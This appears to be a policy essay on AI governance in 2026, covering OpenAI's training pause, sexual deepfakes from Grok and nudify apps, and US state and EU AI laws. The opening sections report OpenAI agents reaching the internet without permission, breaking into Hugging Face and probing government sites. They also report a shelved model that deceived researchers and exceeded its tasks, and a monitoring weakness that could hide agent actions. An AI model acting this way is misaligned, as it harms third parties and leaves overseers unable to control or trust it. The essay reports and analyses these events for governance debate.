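On 25 September OpenAI said its agents had also acted in ways nobody had asked for on US government websites. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the incidents involved the Department of Education and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and apparently exposed no private information. The evaluation company Transluce said agents that seemed to be OpenAI's had also tried and failed to hack an Education Department website. OpenAI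 has not confirmed this.

In an interview, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, described the known escapes as accidents from one cluster of tests in May and June, run under flawed procedures that the company had since dropped. His explanation became less reassuring the same day, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had again reached the internet without permission, the first such case since the company had taken preventive measures.

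None of these incidents came close to the framework's definition of severe harm. The framework also concentrated on models that OpenAI was preparing to release or use widely inside the company, while the models that attacked Hugging Face did so during an experiment. OpenAI admitted in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had not monitored all the training and research in which models could use tools. It later said that the safeguards on its public products would probably have prevented the break-in, so it apparently had suitable protections but had not applied them to its own research.

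### What OpenAI stopped

OpenAI announced its pause on 18 August. It was the first time the company had paused any development for safety reasons, according to Fortune (2026). The pause consisted of several partial stops and mostly affected reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error.

| What OpenAI stopped | When it began | When it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Research use of its latest models with code or internet tools | Straight after the Hugging Face incident | Case by case, under new controls |
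| Reinforcement learning for the latest models it meant to release | After the incident | Two weeks later |
| Work on its next model, Astra, that fell short of new security rules | 7 August | As each piece of work met the rules |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Before 18 August | 28 August |
| Training of its most advanced models | Announced by 26 September | 1 October |

Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not answer a question about when the slowdown began. Outsiders learned of the two-week pause only after it had ended, so they could not check how long it lasted.

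During the August slowdown OpenAI separated risky research from the internet and extended its monitoring. Detectors inside the system monitor a model's activity as it works and pass anything suspicious to other AI programs, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. If these programs find a likely breach of an important security boundary, they alert staff, who are supposed to stop the activity unless they can rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring increases the computing needed for the work it covers by about 20 per cent.

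OpenAI paused training in September after the new case of unauthorised internet access. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". It had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and restarted training on 1 October. The exercise also uncovered a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data-compression program, whose developers have since released a corrected version.

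That pause ended about five days after its announcement. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened. A day earlier, two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems from earlier in the year. They found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its product safeguards, but neither organisation had verified this.

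### Astra and the promise to halt

Astra came closer to testing the framework's wording. In early August, OpenAI's staff concluded that they could not rule out that Astra had Critical hacking ability. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security rules.

Read alone, the 2025 stopping clause suggests a fuller pause than the one OpenAI made. The clause required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards, but OpenAI let some of Astra's training and testing continue. The company could fairly answer that it had not yet confirmed the model was Critical, and that the new security rules were the safeguards the clause called for. But this means that OpenAI wrote the conditions for continuing while it was deciding whether to stop.

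OpenAI wrote in its 2025 framework that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was still working on the new version on 18 August, eleven days after the first warning about Astra.

On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical and judged its safeguards good enough for release. Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. In tests designed to get around its safeguards, it refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also placed tempting targets around some of the hardest tasks from the test that had led to the Hugging Face break-in. With its usual safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol went after these targets in 56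 per cent of the tests, while Astra did so in none.

OpenAI launched the model as GPT-6 Astra within days and at first gave only a small group of testers access to its most advanced hacking skills, much as Anthropic had done with Fable 5. The test results are encouraging, but OpenAI designed the tests, ran them and decided what counted as a pass.

### The model it shelved

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Ray (2026) quotes the company's explanation in her title, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model had disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and expected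 it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help.

OpenAI's decision to shelve the model is the best evidence that the company can regulate itself. No law required it to do so, and few outsiders could have discovered the deception before launch. The episode also shows that a good result with one model does little to guarantee the same with the next. OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model less than a month earlier, and the next version was not fit to release.

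A sceptic can reply that OpenAI had a commercial reason to drop the model, because a model that lies to its users and exceeds its instructions is a bad product. The announcement also came just after the news about government websites, when releasing such a model would have been especially embarrassing. But companies sometimes launch bad products, and OpenAI caught this one in its own tests. Shelving a model is still a smaller step than stopping development, and OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models three days later.

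### Whether the company really stopped itself

OpenAI did stop, and it wrote that the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Chen said the company had moved 5 to 10 per cent of its computing from training to safety work. It also delayed one model and cancelled another while its competitors were free to continue. Sam Altman wrote in August that the whole field would have to agree on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime". Anthropic had dropped its own promise to act unilaterally six months earlier.

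The main objections to treating the pause as evidence that companies can govern themselves are its timing and OpenAI's control over it. OpenAI stopped after its models had broken into another company, and executives had reportedly dismissed safety warnings months earlier. It chose what to pause, kept selling its existing products, and decided when it was confident enough to restart. In September it launched GPT-6 Astra and then two more models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna. Anthropic, by contrast, could not end the June suspension of Fable 5 on its own.

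OpenAI's behaviour is good evidence that a company can slow down without being ordered to once it has seen what its models can do. It is much weaker evidence that a company will stop before anyone is harmed, which is the purpose of the thresholds in a safety framework. The Astra decision partly met that standard, because OpenAI tightened its controls before it knew of any harm from that model. But it did so weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, when public attention made it harder to do nothing. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although it gave the incident as one of two reasons for them in its own announcement.

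Outside checks have improved since. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine the company's models, safeguards and monitoring from the inside. The arrangement has rules for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. It would help most if the assessors also had a say in when a pause ends.

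OpenAI faced no federal penalty for the intrusions. The Commerce Department had acted against Fable 5 over a reported bypass, whereas OpenAI's agents had entered real systems belonging to other people. According to Axios, OpenAI voluntarily told the administration that it would delay Astra. That may have made officials less inclined to act, but they could have acted without OpenAI's consent. When reporters asked Trump in September about a slowdown, he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

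### The price of stopping alone

Commey's model of AI release offers a way to see why a company might stop only after an accident. It assumes that a private developer chooses whatever makes this figure largest:

profit − χ · harm

Harm here means the expected damage to everyone, and χ (chi) is the share of it that the developer bears, for instance through lawsuits or lost customers. For a pause, this means the company stops if χ times the harm the pause would prevent is greater than the profit the company would lose.

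Suppose, for illustration, that a pause costs a company $1 billion in profit and prevents $5 billion in expected harm. The public would want the pause, but the company gains from it only if χ is above 1/5. If rivals take customers during the pause and raise its cost to $3 billion, χ must be above 3/5. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI could expect more press coverage and more lawsuits over any further break-in, so it would bear more of the cost of another one. It also had a better idea of how much harm its models could do. Both changes make a pause more attractive, even to a company that cares no more about safety than before.

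Financial ambitions make pausing harder. According to its leaked prospectus, Anthropic is aiming for a valuation of more than $2 trillion. Investors who buy shares at that valuation are paying for future models, so a delay could cost them a great deal. Anthropic could have found a promise to pause even if its competitors did not harder to keep than in 2023 without being greedy or dishonest.

OpenAI's rivals did not visibly slow down either. Amodei called for slower development, but by Raschka's dates Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.1 by about 1 September, days after OpenAI restarted its largest run. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July and published the weights of its successor in early November. Release dates are imperfect evidence, since companies may have finished most of the training months before, but they give no sign that any rival paused in response to OpenAI.

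The two general training stops lasted about 19 days in total, while closed models were about three months ahead of open ones on Raschka's measure. A leading developer could therefore stop all training for 19 days without losing its lead over open models. Its position against other closed developers is less secure, because a competitor may be only weeks behind or already ahead. A harder safety problem might require a pause of several months. A promise to pause for that long would be much harder to keep, and no leading developer has yet had to keep one.

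## Sexual deepfakes: Grok, "nudify" apps and the laws that followed

A sexual deepfake is a realistic fake image, video or recording that shows an identifiable person naked or in a sexual act. Most victims are women and girls. Unlike the dangers in OpenAI's framework, sexual deepfakes do not require a frontier model. Image models that anyone could download in 2022 can produce such pictures, so a training pause at the leading laboratories would not reduce their number. The companies that host, advertise and sell the tools, and the social networks where the pictures spread, have most of the practical control.

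### From an open model to a "nudify" app

A "nudify" app or website takes a photograph of a clothed person and returns a fake nude. Since the release of Stable Diffusion, an operator has been able to adapt an open-weight image model instead of training one, and charge for access through a web page. Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, found at least two sites that sent users' photographs to a model they labelled as Alibaba's Qwen.

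Other people run a model themselves instead of using a website, often with a small add-on that trains it to depict one person. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), by Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt of the University of Oxford, counted nearly 35,000 such add-ons, mostly on the model-sharing site Civitai. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times, and 96 per cent of the add-ons depicted women.

Several kinds of company stand between the model and the victim, and each could refuse to help.

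| Link in the chain | What it could refuse | What the refusal would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | To train on sexual images, or to publish weights without safeguards | Copies that people already have |
| Model-sharing site | Add-ons that depict real people | Smaller sites and private exchange |
| Hosting, security and sign-in services | Nudify sites as customers | Less careful suppliers |
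| App store | To list the app | Websites |
| Advertising network | The operator's advertisements | Search and word of mouth |
| Payment company | Card payments | Cryptocurrency and free trials |
| Search engine | To show the site in its results | Direct links |
| Social network | To carry the finished image | Private messages |

Most of these companies already ban nudify services, but they enforce the bans unevenly. In July 2025 Indicator, the publication Mantzarlis writes for, studied 85 nudify sites. Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them, and 54 used Google's sign-in system. Together, the sites may have been earning up to $36 million a year. In December 2026 Mantzarlis found that such sites still relied on Cloudflare and Google.

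Google and Apple also allowed apps that can digitally undress people into their stores. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a campaign group, found 55 such apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's, with more than 705 million downloads in total. That total overstates the abuse, because many of the apps also do ordinary photo editing. Both companies removed some of the apps after the group contacted them, so they could evidently have acted earlier.

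In June 2025, Meta sued the company behind the nudify app CrushAI for repeatedly getting advertisements past Meta's reviewers. Eighteen months later, Mantzarlis again found advertisements on Meta for a platform behind one of the sites.

A supplier's refusal can have a large effect when the customer can't replace that supplier. Civitai banned add-ons depicting real people in May 2025, under pressure from its payment companies. In the same month Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos, closed and blamed the loss of a critical service provider. But the ten most-visited nudify sites still had more than 38 million visits in October 2026, about a sixth of them from the European Union.

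Mantzarlis and a colleague also tested ten sites with a lifelike picture of a woman or man who did not exist, to avoid abusing a real person. None of the sites rejected the picture because of its content, eight began generating a nude version without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. The sites mostly relied on a checkbox where users confirm that they have consent. The test can't show what a site would do with a real person's photograph, so Mantzarlis wants regulators to see how the sites process images, or to allow tests with photographs donated by volunteers.

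### What Grok produced on X

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, already had users on his social network X, whereas nudify sites have to find their customers. X users can give Grok public instructions through its account there. According to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*, users got a feature for altering photographs of real people on 29 December 2025. They could post a request under a stranger's photograph, and Grok would publish the altered picture for everyone to see, including the person in it.

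Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, report that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before. Users asked it to undress women and children, put them in bikinis and pose them sexually.

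Two groups estimated how many of these images were sexual.

| | The New York Times | Center for Countering Digital Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 525,000 from 1 to 7 January | 20,000 chosen at random from 29 December to 8 January |
| Who counted | Women | Men, women and children |
| Share judged sexual | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | At least 1.8 million | About 3 million |

The newspaper used one AI model to find images of women and another to classify them as sexual or not, and its staff checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that Musk had unsuccessfully sued in 2023, also used AI to help sort its images. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that CCDH counted 12,995 sexual images in a sample of 20,000, then extrapolated to all of the roughly 4.6 million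 images Grok had made.

The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children. Scaling up gives

101 / 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 23,300

A count of 101 in a random sample has a margin of error of plus or minus 20 or so, so from sampling error alone the true figure could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. The margin for the 3 million estimate is only about 1 per cent. Mistakes and choices in sorting the images affect that estimate far more, since CCDH counted swimwear and underwear as sexual.

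Neither estimate shows how many images were illegal. CCDH did not look at the original photographs or the prompts and could not tell who had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Some people will have edited pictures of themselves. Even so, two different methods both produced estimates in the millions.

Mr. Deepfakes had 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Grok could exceed that within days because it was free, easy to use and part of a large social network.

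### What X changed, and under what pressure

X first responded publicly by blaming its users. Early in January, its safety account warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). X then changed Grok twice in a week.

| Date in January 2026 | Pressure from governments | Change to Grok |
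|---|---|---|
| 5 | Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, contacts X and gives it until 9 January to explain itself | |
| 8 | The European Commission orders X to keep its records on Grok | |
| 8–9 | | Only paying users can have Grok's account on X make images |
| 10–11 | Indonesia and then Malaysia block Grok | |
| 12 | Ofcom opens a formal investigation | |
| 14 | California's attorney general opens an investigation | X stops all users from having Grok's account put real people in revealing clothes |
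| 26 | The Commission opens a formal investigation | |

The restriction to paying users came on the eve of Ofcom's deadline, as reported in Law Society Gazette's *British watchdog opens Grok AI illegal-content probe* (2026). It sharply reduced the number of images, but subscribers could still make them. The ban for everyone came after two countries blocked Grok and hours after California acted. These dates are consistent with outside pressure having led X to act, but they can't show which regulator mattered most, and X was also facing public outrage and bad publicity.

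X had a commercial reason to wait. On 6 January its head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images. The Malaysian and Indonesian blocks penalised the company immediately, whereas the British and European cases could lead to a fine only much later. Malaysia restored access on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February, after the company promised further safeguards.

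The changes also left gaps. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly refused to put women in bikinis on X but still put them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Its separate app and website still let people make sexual content in private. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that 29 per cent of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X on 15 January. According to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), a later Reuters test found that Grok still sexualised photographs of people even when told that they had not consented. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that another investigation had found explicit material still on the platform.

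### The investigations eleven months later

When X announced its wider restriction, Ofcom called it "a welcome development" but kept its case open, according to Reuters' *UK regulator says its X deepfake probe will continue* (2026). The case was still undecided on 14 October, according to the latest update of Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), and had been narrowed to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom dropped the part about children's access to pornography for now, because X had fixed a fault that let some unverified accounts see it. If Ofcom finds a breach, it must issue provisional findings and let X respond before it can fine the company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to order payment companies and advertisers to withdraw from X, or internet providers to block the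 site.

Britain's Online Safety Act also leaves a gap around Grok itself. Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications determined xAI out of jurisdiction for investigation into X* reports that Ofcom decided in February that it could not pursue xAI in this case. Katten's *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms* explains that the Act treats an AI image shared on a social network like any other post, but does not cover a chatbot that talks to one user at a time, doesn't search several websites and can't produce pornography. A chatbot that can produce pornography must keep children out, but that doesn't protect an adult whose photograph someone else uploads. The Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, has opened a separate investigation, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*.

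The European case rests on the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. The European Commission is examining whether X did this before it added Grok's functions (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Vergnolle (2026) found in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a risk. One report called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". She also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

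The case was still open on 3 December 2026. The Commission's only earlier fine against X under the act, €120 million for other breaches, took two years. X clearly failed at self-assessment when it left Grok out of its reports, and the slow response shows how long a company can benefit from such a failure even when a regulator has the power to punish it.

### Removing images: the Take It Down Act

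President Trump signed the Take It Down Act in May 2025. The act made it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, whether real or fake, with up to two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. It gave platforms another year to set up a removal procedure, so they had no duty under it during the Grok episode.

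Since 19 May 2026, sites and apps that host users' content have had 48 hours to remove such an image after a valid request. They must also look for copies, as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explained in the Hays Post (2026). A request must identify the image, include a signature and contact details, and state in good faith that the person did not consent, according to Playboy's *Report and Remove Nonconsensual Intimate Images (TAKE IT DOWN Act)*. Victims can report a platform that misses the deadline to the FTC, following the instructions in its *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026).

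The commission sent warning letters to a dozen websites as the duty took effect, according to Newsroom America. A platform that ignores the duty risks a civil penalty of about $53,000 for each violation.

Removal works best against a small number of images that somebody has already found. CCDH's figures imply that Grok made about 190 sexualised images a minute. At that rate, it would have made about 547,000 more in the 48 hours a platform has to deal with one removal request. The victim also has to see the picture, recognise it and report it to every site.

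Fingerprints reduce some of that work. StopNCII, a free service for adults, calculates a fingerprint of the picture on the victim's device and sends participating platforms only the fingerprint. For photographs it uses an algorithm called PDQ, whose 256-bit fingerprints change little when someone resizes or compresses a picture. Two pictures normally count as the same if their fingerprints differ by 31 bits or fewer. This can stop people from reposting a known picture, but a nudify app can make a new one from the same photograph, and its fingerprint will probably not match. Ofcom (2026) warned companies in September that they had only weeks left to install measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

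### Punishing the maker and banning the tool

American federal law punishes publication, so a person who makes a fake nude of an adult and keeps it private has generally committed no federal crime. In England and Wales, sharing such images has been an offence since January 2024. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also made it an offence to create one or ask someone else to, but ministers did not bring that part into force until February 2026, after the Grok images had appeared. In January 2026 the government also announced an offence of supplying nudification tools, to be added to a crime bill that already targeted AI models built to generate child sexual abuse material.

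The European Union has acted most directly against the tools. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the EU's AI Act did not include a ban. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the Council, which represents national governments, and the European Parliament both added one after the Grok episode. They agreed on the outline in May, according to Law Society Gazette's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), and the ban took effect on 2 December.

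Michael McNamara, one of the Parliament's negotiators, called it "an outright ban" in European Parliament's *AI Act*. The final text, in European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is narrower. It forbids a company to offer an AI system in two situations:

1. The system is meant to produce intimate images without consent, or child sexual abuse material.
2. The system isn't meant for this, but users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it without significant technical changes, and it lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent them and to correct reported misuse.

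The second rule is the relevant one for a general tool like Grok. A developer may build a model that can produce nudity, but must add suitable protections, such as cleaned training data, refusals, filters or monitoring, and keep them close to the state of the art. Images of adults are lawful if the people shown consent, and the rule makes exceptions for medicine and authorised testing. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover.

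The ban also covers only realistic depictions of intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, so it does not apply to a picture of an adult in a bikini, however humiliating. The American act has a similar limit. The rules that the episode inspired would therefore not have prohibited many of the images CCDH counted, though another law might have. British law covers slightly more because it treats a person shown in underwear as being in an intimate state.

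Under the EU text, which corrections are reasonable for an open-weight model depends partly on how the developer releases it. Like any rule on open weights, this one must have its main effect before release. The words "significant technical modification" leave it unclear whether the original model's developer is responsible for failing to foresee an add-on that users can download to produce fake nudes within minutes. The Commission has published draft guidelines and is taking comments until 8 January 2027.

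| | Supplying the tool | Making an image of an adult | Sharing the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, federal law | No general ban | No general ban | Crime since May 2025; 48-hour removal since May 2026 |
| England and Wales | Offence announced in January 2026 | Crime since February 2026 | Crime since January 2024; platforms must also act |
| European Union | Ban since 2 December 2026 | Ban on professional use; national laws for private use | Platform duties; all members must make it a crime by June 2027 |
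| Effect on an open model at home | Works only before someone downloads it | Applies where making is a crime, but police seldom find out | Applies once the image appears |

Rules on sharing remain necessary even where the tools are illegal, as the last row shows. The EU ban doesn't normally apply to a private person who makes a fake nude at home, because the AI Act excludes personal, non-professional use. An EU directive on violence against women requires member states to punish people who make and then publish such images, but not those who keep them private. The English offence does cover someone who uses an open model alone, but police will usually learn of it only if that person shows somebody the picture or if officers search the computer for another reason.

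A tool ban can still reduce harm by making abuse less convenient, because most users of nudify sites presumably want a result in a few clicks and would not install a model. Mantzarlis could still open nine of the ten most-visited nudify sites in Germany and Italy on the first day of the ban, but that is too early to judge enforcement, particularly against operators who hide their identity or work outside the EU.

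The European Commission has started with the companies that lead users to nudify apps. *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* says the Commission had asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop the apps from spreading. These companies are easy to find and have a lot to lose, so pressure on them may work faster than pursuing app operators one by one.

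Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed another rule when it had not finished enforcing the Digital Services Act. Her argument is strong for Grok on X, because the act already required X to assess that risk. It is weaker for a small nudify site, which is not a very large platform and may not be a platform at all. The new rule also depends partly on the act. For AI inside a very large platform, regulators are supposed to start with the platform's own risk reports, and X left Grok out of its reports.

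### Wrongful removals and free speech

Civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation opposed the Take It Down Act's removal procedure because people could use it to suppress lawful material, including news photographs, consensual pornography and embarrassing pictures of politicians. The act protects platforms that remove lawful material in good faith, and it gives the person who posted the image no right to have it restored.

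Suppose a platform thinks that a request is genuine with probability p. Ignoring a genuine request costs it a penalty F if the regulator notices, which happens with probability q. Removing a lawful post costs it c in lost business. Deleting is cheaper when

p · q · F > (1 − p) · c

If F is $53,000, q is 1 per cent and c is $1, the platform saves money by deleting when p is above about 0.2 per cent, meaning that more than about one request in 530 is genuine. The values of q and c are guesses, but the platform will lean towards deletion under almost any realistic values, because most of the harm from a wrongful removal falls on somebody else.

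Copyright law has had a similar procedure since 1998, which offers some evidence. *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), by Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, found that nearly 30 per cent of a large sample of automated takedown requests were of questionable validity. Copyright law does let users object and ask for their material back.

Supporters of the act reply that a reviewer can usually see at once whether a picture is explicit, whereas copyright disputes depend on ownership and fair use. Wrongly removing a lawful post also does less harm than leaving a fake nude up, because the platform can restore the post a week later, but a victim can't undo a week of classmates or colleagues sharing the image. Both points support a short deadline, but neither justifies denying the poster an appeal. Congress could add an appeal that keeps the image offline until the platform decides, which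 would do victims little harm.

Minnesota banned nudification technology in 2026, and xAI sued in July to overturn the law. Mike Masnick, who writes about technology law at Techdirt, has no sympathy for nudify apps or for Musk, but he thinks the law is "ridiculously overbroad" and probably unconstitutional. He also thinks a badly written ban lets Musk pose as a defender of free speech.

The rulings on election deepfakes show the legal challenges such a law has to survive. In 2024 California banned some deceptive AI-generated material about candidates and required large platforms to remove or label it. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advertisement that imitated Kamala Harris's voice, challenged the laws together with X and others. A federal judge blocked the ban that October and struck it down in August 2025 because it restricted political speech, including satire, far more than necessary.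 He also rejected the removal requirement because Section 230, a federal statute, generally protects platforms from state liability for what their users post. In early 2026 another federal judge struck down Hawaii's election deepfake law in a case brought by the satirical site The Babylon Bee.

Sexual deepfakes are easier to restrict than political ones. Political speech gets the strongest protection. A candidate can also answer a fake video with a true statement, but a woman who proves that a nude picture of her is fake still has to live with people looking at it. The highest courts of Vermont, Illinois and Minnesota have upheld laws against sharing real intimate images without consent. A challenger could argue that those decisions protected private facts and that a fake reveals none, but I would expect courts to accept the better argument, that the victim's face and body are real even if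 the picture isn't.

Section 230 is less of an obstacle to the Take It Down Act than to state laws, because Congress can make exceptions to its own statute and states cannot. Section 230 may also give less protection to a company whose own chatbot creates the picture than to one that only hosts a user's post. American courts have not settled that question, which would matter a great deal for Grok.

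### Watermarks and provenance labels

Some laws require companies to mark AI images instead of suppressing them. Since 2 August 2026 the EU has required labels on deepfakes and machine-readable marks in AI-generated content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Systems already on sale had until 2 December to comply, as the European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* explains.

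Developers mostly use two methods to mark AI-generated images. A provenance label is a signed record attached to the file that lists which tool made the image and who edited it. The signature makes the record hard to forge, but a screenshot or an upload can remove the record. A watermark is a faint pattern in the picture itself, so it survives ordinary copying better.

Watermarks rarely produce false accusations. Suppose a watermark hides 100 binary digits and a detector reports a match if at least 75 are correct. An unmarked image matches each digit by chance half the time, so the probability of a false match is

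P(at least 75 of 100) ≈ 0.0000003

or about one in 3.5 million. OpenAI's text detector for GPT-2, by contrast, would have wrongly flagged thousands of posts in every hundred thousand. The watermark's weakness is that its absence proves nothing, because the image may come from a model that adds no mark or from someone who removed it.

Recent tests have exposed both weaknesses. In a competition at the 2024 NeurIPS conference, the winning team removed about 95 per cent of the watermarks while preserving image quality. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded a labelled AI video to eight large platforms, and only YouTube provided any information about its origin, in a description viewers had to open. Indicator published a larger test that month, in which platforms labelled only about 30 per cent of 516 posts of AI-generated content. The platform failures are easier to correct than the technical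 ones, since the companies had already promised to read and display the labels.

Labels do little for the victims of sexual deepfakes. They can stop people from believing a false picture, which may help someone whose employer or family has been deceived. But many people who share a fake nude already know it is fake, and on X the pictures appeared under Grok's own name. A mark is more useful to investigators, who could use it to identify the service that made an image and then ask that service for the account behind it. This would not work for an image made with an open model on a private computer, because there is no such account.

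## Binding laws in US states and the European Union

Laws against sexual deepfakes deal with tools that anyone can already get. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have also passed laws for developers of the most capable models. These laws cover risks such as help with biological weapons and large cyberattacks. A company can't drop these duties as it can a pledge. But the American laws mostly require developers to disclose what they are doing, and only the European law lets a regulator take a model off the market.

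### The bill California's governor vetoed

California came close to enacting a stricter law in August 2024, when the legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan before training began, protect the weights from theft and keep the ability to shut the model down. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Independent auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026.

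The state's attorney general could have asked a court to stop a violation. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat, the fine could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30 per cent for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the maximum fines would have been $10 million and $30 million.

The shutdown duty in Wiener's bill applied only to copies that the developer controlled, so companies that publish weights could have met it. Supporters of open models fought the bill because these companies would still have been responsible for some of what other people did with cheaply modified copies. OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed it. After late amendments, Anthropic concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

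Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, when a small specialised model could be just as dangerous, and that it did not account for whether a model was used in a risky setting. He thought it could give the public a false sense of security.

DeepSeek-R1, which appeared less than four months later, supports part of his argument. A common estimate of training compute is six operations for each active weight and each token of training text. R1's base model uses 37 billion weights at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

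6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

This is about a thirtieth of the threshold in SB 1047, so the bill would not have covered one of the strongest open models of its time. A fixed threshold also covers less over time, because better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability.

However, compute explains most of the differences among the best models, so a compute threshold identifies the leaders when they first appear but misses the cheaper models that later match them. The veto left small models as unregulated as large ones.

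### Three state laws

Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and they recommended more transparency and a system for reporting incidents. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which follows that approach.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, comply with it, and report on each new model before release. It also bars retaliation against employees who report serious dangers. Developers must send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. These summaries matter because a model can do damage before its release, as in the Hugging Face break-in.

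The law therefore makes a company's promise legally binding, but the company still decides what to promise. A developer can change an inconvenient framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. OpenAI's clause about lowering its safeguards if a rival does so could be lawful.

Vague promises are also hard to enforce. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework seemed to require for a model with High hacking ability. OpenAI replied that it had complied and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Only the attorney general can take such a dispute to court.

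New York's RAISE Act started out stricter. Its sponsors' statement, New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes and AM Bores*, describes a requirement that the largest companies write safety and security protocols for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or automated crime. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million after that. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December only after the legislature's leaders agreed to amendments that removed the release ban, cut the fines by 90%, and brought the act close to California's law.

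| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act, most powerful models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations, and others the Commission designates |
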